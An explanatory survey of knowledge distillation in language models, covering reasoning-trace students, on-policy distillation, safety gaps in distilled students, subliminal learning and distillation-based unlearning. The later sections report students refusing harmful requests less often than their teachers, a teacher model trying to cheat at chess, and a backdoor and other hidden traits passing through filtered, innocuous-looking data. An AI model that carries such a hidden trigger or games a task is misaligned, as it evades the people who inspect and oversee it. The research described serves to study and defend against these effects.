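The researchers then let the program use a pretrained model without counting the model towards the program's length. The program then only has to contain the information needed to adapt the model to the task, as a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit.

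Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school maths problems. The programs used to adapt them were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Pretraining was necessary for these gains. The smaller Olmo 3 7B reached 67.6% at best, but the same methods never got a version with random parameters past 1.1%.

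The last few points can require a far longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving at maths until the program was about 6 gigabytes long. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar pattern from a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples while reasoning kept improving with more.

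With enough data, instruction-and-answer pairs can replace ordinary pretraining. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion such pairs. Language models matched each document with questions from real users and extracted the answers from the document, keeping at least 80% of each answer in the original wording. Models trained from scratch on these pairs gave better answers than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. Here AI systems improved the training of other AI systems, but the new models were not copying a teacher, because the knowledge in the pairs came mostly from the people who wrote the documents. An exemption for copies would not obviously cover this.

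Training sets that target one ability transfer skill at a much smaller scale. When Cheng and colleagues trained a student model on 150 million tokens targeting a single ability, its score on that ability rose by an average of 4.8 points, while its scores on other abilities fell by 1.6. The abilities that improved most gained less from the tokens after the first 80 million than from the earlier ones.

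*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a much larger gain from text alone. The main student was Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open-weight model that had to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering a list of products. It completed 1.0% of the tasks before training and 29.8% after imitating successful attempts by GPT-5.5, a closed model. Part of that first jump may again come from learning the format, because the test requires every response to have five parts in a fixed order.

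In tasks with many steps, a student trained by imitation learns only from situations that the teacher got into, so its own mistakes put it in situations it hasn't trained on. Ishmam and Marino therefore let the student try the tasks and gave its failures to GPT-5.5, which found the first wrong step and rewrote everything from that step on. They also found that the teacher's wording was much further from what the student would have produced than the teacher's decisions were. Ordinary fine-tuning would have mostly trained the student on the wording, with only a few percent of the loss coming from the actions that fixed the mistake. So they had GPT-5.5 imitate the student's writing style, and they gave more weight to the sentences that made the right action more likely.

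The student's success rate rose to 41.1%, against 70.9% for GPT-5.5. When the corrections stayed in the teacher's own style, it reached only 33.0%, so copying the style interfered with copying the skill. The student became better at checking its work and getting out of loops. It reached 26.9% with a weaker model as the editor and 24.3% when it corrected its own failures. The skill was still narrow, and every student completed fewer than 8% of the tasks on live websites.

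The form of the answers can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 100,000 examples in which people had written out the reasoning behind each answer. The model's maths score rose from 14.5 to 40.0, whereas training on the Alpaca data had lowered it to 9.5. Developers can now get much longer worked solutions of this kind from reasoning models.

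## Training on reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1 and later students

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. A developer can fine-tune a student on such traces the way the Stanford group fine-tuned Alpaca, and the student learns much more than Alpaca did.

### What a trace adds to an answer

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek printed some of their training samples. In one, the problem is to find the whole number *n* for which the smallest value of a certain sum of *n* square roots is also a whole number. The answer is 12. A student trained only on the answer would have to produce "12" in one step, and the easiest way to reduce its loss would be to memorise the question with its answer. In the trace, the model treats each square root as the long side of a right triangle,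 uses calculus to show that the minimum is √(*n*⁴ + 289), factorises to get *n* = 12, and checks that this gives 145. Each step follows from the text before it, so a student trained on the trace has a fair chance of learning to predict it, and most of the steps are useful in other problems.

A student that has learned to write traces also uses more computation on each problem. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so writing 6,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 6,000 times as much as answering with a single token.

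Traces also include wrong turns and corrections. People who write worked solutions usually leave these out, and the DeepSeek researchers suspect that this makes human solutions a poor guide to reasoning.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's traces came from reinforcement learning. The researchers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and had it attempt each problem 16 times. A program gave each attempt a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer, and training then raised or lowered the probability of attempt *i* according to its advantage:

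*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The researchers did not show the model how to reason, yet its score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%.

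They made the students as follows:

1. They took a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of R1 from after its first round of reinforcement learning, and had it answer each prompt several times.
2. They kept only the correct answers and threw out traces that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 samples.
3. They added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and the like, partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.
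4. They fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on the whole set, going through it two or three times.

The set contained 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, well over a thousand times as many as in the Alpaca data. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. The researchers expected it to improve the students substantially, but wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

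| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher, 671B) | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Student: Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Student: Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Student: Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Student: Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Student: Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Student: Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% |

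The checkpoint that wrote the reasoning traces scored 74.0% on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 1.4 points lower, a gap of less than one problem out of 30. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the student scored 62.1% and the checkpoint scored 70.7%. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. In these students, distillation transferred a way of working through problems better than it transferred knowledge of science.

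Pretraining still mattered, as it had for Alpaca. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Qwen's developers had already specialised in mathematics. After training on the same samples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the slightly larger Llama student by five points.

The model in the second-to-last row had the same 32-billion-parameter base as the best student, but it learned by reinforcement learning instead of from R1's traces. DeepSeek trained it for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, over five million attempts in all, and it finished 25 points behind the student on AIME. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU hours, while producing the training samples took 5,000. Distillation took less compute because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

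With a good teacher, a developer can now train a better student of the same size. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, mentions an 8-billion-parameter student of a newer version of R1. The student scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1.

### On-policy distillation

Like the web-browsing student that imitated GPT-5.5, a student fine-tuned on traces gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, and it has many chances to make one in a trace of several thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student learns from its own attempts, but the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

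Thinking Machines Lab compares the two methods to learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token. This is quick, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything.
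3. Training makes tokens that the teacher considers unlikely less probable, and tokens that it favours more probable.

The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. With *q* for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's, as before, its value at each token is

*D* = E[log *q*(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁) − log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁)]

where E is the average over text that the student writes. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 60%. If the teacher gave that token 6%, the penalty is log(0.6/0.06), or about 2.3. If the teacher gave it 90%, the penalty is about −0.4, which is a small reward. If the two models always agree, the loss is zero and there is nothing left to learn.

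In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the question is about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the words where the student's reasoning started to go wrong. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

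Classical distillation penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL instead penalises it for writing things the teacher would not, so the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of solving a problem. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this makes the student's answers less varied and that training becomes unstable where the teacher is unsure, so they add the classical loss back in at those points.

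Like soft targets, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the teacher is the developer's own model or an open-weight one.

The best-known test is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Yang, Li and colleagues. The Qwen team put only its largest models through a full four-stage training process and made six smaller ones by distillation, first on the teachers' written outputs and then on-policy. To see whether the second step was worthwhile, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student after the first step and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

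| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on written outputs | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the teacher model already existed. It also still outperformed the student, as Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the team's two teachers, scored 81.4% on AIME 2024.

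Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with the same family of models. A student fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts scored 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% by more fine-tuning, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the teacher's traces. Nobody ran the longer fine-tuning, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the early trend would have continued to two million prompts.

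On-policy distillation is now common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or something close to it. It does not always work, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training has not already covered. A higher benchmark score alone does not make a teacher suitable. Teachers of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family were practically equivalent for training a student.

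On-policy distillation can also make a model more efficient without teaching it to solve new problems. LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI group, used the ordinary version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the student and a version that wrote shorter traces as the teacher. The student's traces became shorter and its performance stayed the same.

### Small students and long traces

The DeepSeek results might suggest that long traces are good for any student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used 7,500 mathematics problems and trained each student twice, once on long traces with second thoughts and corrections and once on short, direct solutions. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests:

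| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students showed the same pattern, and the change again came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. This pattern resembles the capacity gap in image classifiers. Li and colleagues found that mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions partly remedied the problem, bringing the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9.

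Yet DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on long traces, scored 83.9% on MATH-500. It had about a hundred times as many training samples as Li and colleagues' students, and its base model already specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap for a student with that kind of base model. Their test may also have lowered the long-trace students' scores, because each model always chose its most probable next token. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this makes models with long traces repeat themselves. Li and colleagues' finding probably shows only that long traces are a poor choice for small general-purpose students with little training data.

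### Whether distillation adds solvable problems

A higher score can mean that a model now solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it used to get right occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated the two with a measure called pass@*k*. A problem counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

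pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one can solve only the first.

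Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's traces for the AIME problems it rarely solved, and five of the six clear cases included at least one correct derivation.

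Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student could solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly improves what a model can already do, while distillation can give a student new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives results for an 8-billion-parameter student allowed 64 attempts at each problem. The student solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after on-policy distillation. The exam has 30 problems, so the gain from distillation was one problem, as it was on AIME 2025. These results are consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion but add very little evidence for it.

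Two replies accept much of the result but dispute its explanation or how far it applies. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the wider range of problems that distilled students can solve to new knowledge in the teacher's traces rather than new patterns of reasoning. If so, training on traces about things the student already knows should make it more accurate without widening that range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way for reinforcement learning to widen the range too. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or just past the limit of what a model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose for both one attempt and 256 attempts in models from three families. But because the method includes a teacher, it doesn't show that reinforcement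 learning alone would have widened the range.

Reinforcement learning can also give people abilities they did not have in practice, by making a model's rare successes reliable. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use unless somebody can tell which attempt was right, and that is often difficult outside mathematics and programming. On any test that allows one attempt, the added reliability counts as capability growth.

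The two explanations of the distilled students' gains are new knowledge and new ways of reasoning. Both start with something the teacher had, which is the main point for the exemption. The student's large gain in range over its own base model is therefore a large transfer.

### Microsoft's case against inherited ability

Some developers avoid distilling other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model built on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material and tried to remove text generated by language models from the web pages it collected. Reinforcement learning then began with a model that had never trained on a reasoning trace. The finished model has about a trillion parameters, uses 35 billion of them for each token, and scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

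Microsoft AI concedes that distillation is the faster way to acquire ability, but argues that imitated ability lacks the steerability and robustness a model needs to keep improving over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* adds that an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations.

The score shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without a third-party teacher. It is weaker evidence for the robustness claim, because the natural test would be to compare the model with a distilled copy of the same base model given the same reinforcement learning. The Substack newsletter kenhuangus calls the claim plausible but notes that Microsoft asserts this benefit more than it measures it. Tuan (2026), in *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models*,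 points out that Microsoft's own recipe includes self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a version of itself. On that reading, the objection is to depending on somebody else's model. Tuan distils models commercially and has an interest in the answer, but Microsoft's report does describe the self-distillation.

The evidence from Qwen3 is mixed on this point. Reinforcement learning raised the distilled student's AIME 2024 score by 12.6 points, so the student could still improve after distillation, but its score with 64 attempts did not rise. If Microsoft AI is right, distilled models are poor starting points for building better ones, and exempting them would be safer. Otherwise, a distilled model gives a developer a cheap head start.

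### Reinforcement learning after distillation

By the earlier definitions, the DeepSeek students are a clear case of transfer without growth. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, so *F* was about 80 among the models that DeepSeek compared. The best student's *s′* was 72.6. None of the six students matched R1 on either mathematics test. Distillation made smaller models capable of this kind of work, which reduced the memory needed to run one.

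The training objective helps explain why. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has reached the minimum of the distillation loss, so the loss provides no signal for improving beyond the teacher. In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on a teacher's output, so a model's reward can keep rising even after it outperforms every other model.

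In practice, distillation sometimes adds information that the teacher's outputs alone don't contain. DeepSeek, for example, discarded incorrect answers before training, which gave the students information about which attempts were right. Some students also beat their teachers on individual benchmarks. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model scored 78.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, against 74.0% for the checkpoint that generated the traces. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) presents a version of on-policy distillation meant to move students further in the direction that training moved the teacher.

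Developers also often apply reinforcement learning after distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the two as successive stages in training a family of models that handle images and text. A small student trained this way will usually still be behind the best large models, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student was, but a large student can become a frontier model, as R1 did. R1's developers fine-tuned the base model on edited traces from R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model again on filtered outputs from the resulting model, and applied reinforcement learning once more. Both fine-tuning steps trained one model on another's outputs, and R1 matched the best reasoning model that DeepSeek compared it with.

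Distillation and reinforcement learning can happen in the same training step. In Miles, the training software that LMSYS describes, developers can combine the two by leaving on the reward for solving the task, or set that reward to zero for pure distillation.

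## What a distilled copy loses and what it inherits unnoticed

On AIME, DeepSeek's best student came within two points of the checkpoint that taught it. It would be natural to assume that the student is also about as safe as its teacher. Wang calls this kind of inference the retention assumption. If *m* is a benchmark score, *c* is some other ability, *T* is the teacher and *S* is the student, the assumption is

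*m*(*S*) ≈ *m*(*T*) ⟹ *c*(*S*) ≈ *c*(*T*)

Nothing in distillation guarantees this. Training compares the two models only on selected outputs for selected inputs, so Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection, much as a shadow keeps an object's outline but not its depth. The loss in ability *c* is the average difference between the two models on inputs where *c* matters:

Δ = E[*d*(*φ*(*T*, *x*), *φ*(*S*, *x*))]

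Here *x* is one of those inputs, *φ* records the relevant behaviour and *d* measures the difference. For refusals, *x* would be a harmful request and *φ* would record whether the model refuses. If teacher and student disagree on 30 of 100 such requests, Δ is 0.3, even if their maths scores are identical.

Wang lists nine losses that a good score can hide:

| What the student may lose | Evidence that Wang cites |
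|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities for alternative answers | Students can improve while still failing to match them |
| Internal representations | Students inherit some properties of the teacher's representations and not others |
| Reliability on unusual inputs and for subgroups | Gains on familiar text need not carry over to other text, and effects differ between groups |
| Privacy | Students can reveal examples that the teacher memorised |
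| Calibration, or knowing when not to answer | Students don't automatically inherit well-judged confidence |
| A sound process | Students trained on fixed teacher text get no practice with their own errors |
| Grounding in evidence | Good answers can come with badly chosen sources |
| The boundary between safe and unsafe requests | A student can refuse in the right style but at the wrong times |
| Rare cases and variety | Models trained repeatedly on generated data lose uncommon patterns |

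The evidence is uneven. In one study of distilled code models, the students kept their accuracy, but under adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause mistakes) their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. The study also found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores missed. For grounding, Wang relies on research into retrieval and citation, which makes a loss plausible but doesn't measure it.

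Wang accepts that some differences are improvements, since a student may drop a teacher's bad habits. Wang proposes a Distillation Loss Statement, in which developers would name the abilities that matter for the student's intended use, report how they tested them and justify the losses they accept.

### Safety tests of the R1 students

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1, its 70-billion-parameter student, and Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-tuned model from which DeepSeek made the student. They sent each model harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The table shows the share judged safe.

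| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench: 5,694 prompts based on laws and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE: 377 prompts about cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter: 500 prompts about misusing the ability to run code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing: 200 conversations with a simulated victim | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests. It was less safe than R1, its teacher, on two and safer on one, so it had not simply copied its teacher's safety behavior. All three models did badly on phishing, where OpenAI's closed model o3-mini behaved safely 95.0% of the time.

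The student did not make up for this by refusing fewer harmless questions. It fully answered 94.8% of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 96.8% for Llama. When both models gave unsafe responses on AirBench, the student's were generally more helpful to the person asking. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the student's stronger abilities.

Results were milder in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench. The students refused between 55.1% and 62.9% of the benchmark's risky questions and gave harmful answers to between 0.9% and 7.1%. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% and gave no harmful answers, so every student was less safe than the teacher on both measures.

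The group also compared the students with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. On average, the students refused slightly less often (59.4% against 60.7%) but gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of distillation because, according to DeepSeek, five of the six students started from pretrained models without that instruction tuning. The exception, the 70-billion-parameter student, gave harmful answers in Chinese half as often as Llama 3.3, the reverse of the English result, so a safety score in one language is evidently a poor predictor of safety in another.

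The researchers then fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and step-by-step reasoning. Refusals rose by 18 percentage points, with no noticeable loss in reasoning. A developer can therefore make a student safer with far less training data than was used to distill it.

### Why students refuse less

One reason is that the students' training data may have contained few refusals. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's training samples were solutions to reasoning problems, and the students' traces came from a checkpoint before the final round of reinforcement learning, which gave R1 its main harmlessness training. Training a student only to match solutions to maths problems doesn't require it to learn how its teacher handles dangerous requests.

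Adding refusals does not reliably fix this. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then counted the models' unsafe answers to 3,150 other prompts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
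| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Every student moved away from its teacher, although Llama's change could be due to chance. The researchers partly attribute the damage to o1-mini's longer, more nuanced answers about sensitive topics, which made up about a third of the set by an automated count. Removing those answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. All three students also lost between five and eight points on grade-school maths, which suggests that the training disrupted more than their refusals.

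Fine-tuning can also weaken a student's existing refusals, even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used about 15,000 ordinary instructions to distill larger models into smaller ones from the same three families. Both teachers and students had already had safety training. The researchers used four test sets to measure how often the students complied with harmful requests. In each student's largest increase on any set, the rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama, from 16.0% to 51.4% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the increases were between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points.

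Fine-tuning on the same examples without a teacher did nearly the same damage to Gemma and Qwen on those sets, so much of the damage seems to come from further training in general rather than from copying. Presenting the examples as plain text instead of in chat format preserved more of the refusals but improved usefulness less.

A company that runs a teacher model on its own servers can also check requests and answers with a separate safety system. *DeepSeek-R1* reports safety tests in which R1 gave unsafe responses about 10% of the time with DeepSeek's external risk control and more than 20% of the time without it. A student lacks that system, but so does a downloaded copy of R1, so this loss comes from releasing the weights and not from distillation.

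Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, treat these gaps as part of a general pattern in which capability transfers more easily than control. They suggest designing models whose abilities depend on internal stability constraints, so that a student could not copy the abilities without the constraints. They offer no experiments, and nobody yet knows whether such a model would work.

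### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment works like this:

1. A standing instruction tells a language model that it loves owls.
2. This teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
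3. The researchers throw out every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often after training only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's harmful tendencies could pass to students in a similar way.

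van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per trait and confirmed the effect. Their most extreme case was a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump. It named Trump in about 78% of its answers, while a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, did so in 0.06%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish panda-loving teachers' sequences from ordinary ones. But the effect varied a lot. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers, some animals became less popular after training, and a model called Ministral hardly changed.

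Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In simplified form, suppose training moved the teacher's parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + *δ*, and the student starts at θ₀. If *δ* is small, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about *Jδ*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change gives

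*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore cannot push the student's parameters away from the teacher's direction, and usually pushes them towards it. The argument gives no estimate of how strongly any particular trait will appear. It also does not apply if the student starts from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues' attempted transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related account, in which a student needs the teacher's internal structure to link odd patterns in the numbers to the preference that produced them.

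Later results suggest that the shared starting point helps but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied one condition at a time in small pretrained models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students trained on number sequences preferred the target animal more than any control student did. Among these students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

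In on-policy distillation, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the student can learn the preference more directly with this method, because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, including "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a variant of the method, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

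Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They found that the effect peaked with an add-on of intermediate size and vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one student model gave "wolf" as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 12.9% of the time under an empty one. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so "artifact" is too strong, but the effect is still fragile.

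Training data can carry traces of a teacher's hidden instruction even when the trait fails to transfer to the student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama 3 students hardly changed, yet the researchers could approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the training data.

Favourite animals are harmless, but other traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, had teachers produce unrelated text or numbers and trained students derived from the same base model:

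| Teacher's trait | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game it can't win fairly | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

Another student partly learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Its teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, though its training data contained neither names nor French.

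The letter-counting result bears directly on the exemption because the capability transferred without leaving a visible trace. An inspector reading the student's 11,000 training examples would have found ordinary answers and nothing about counting letters. Filtering has the same weakness. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that students still picked up harmful behaviour after another model had screened out openly harmful text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher's fondness for dolphins passed to the student through faithful paraphrases, raising the student's preference for dolphins by about 18 points even when the text contradicted that preference. That paper suggests tracking where training data came from and testing the teacher itself.

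A smaller student cannot start from all of its teacher's parameters, so compression distillation should mostly produce the weaker transfer of hidden traits that Tang and colleagues found between different models. The stronger effect is a risk when a lab trains one version of a model on the outputs of another version with the same base, as DeepSeek did to make R1. This evidence suggests that hidden traits are more likely to pass between successive versions of a model than from a model to a smaller copy.

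### Leaving an ability out on purpose

A student's starting parameters also matter when developers want it to lack an ability its teacher has. Developers who want a model without knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, can filter the pretraining data, which is laborious, or suppress the knowledge afterwards. Suppression, known as unlearning, usually hides an ability without deleting it, so a little further training brings it back.

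In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can bring a suppressed capability closer to being removed. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean. Next, they trained a randomly initialized model of the same design to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. In another experiment, they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

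To find out what remained, the researchers retrained each model on the missing skill and measured how quickly it learned. The suppressed models recovered the skill quickly, while the students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model never trained on it. When the researchers instead trained the original bilingual model to imitate one never trained on Korean, its outputs matched almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. The hidden ability was in the parameters, and a student with fresh parameters did not inherit it.

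Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − *α*) · θ(suppressed) + *αβN*

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its scale, and *α* sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer who already planned to distil a model would need to add little beyond the suppression step.

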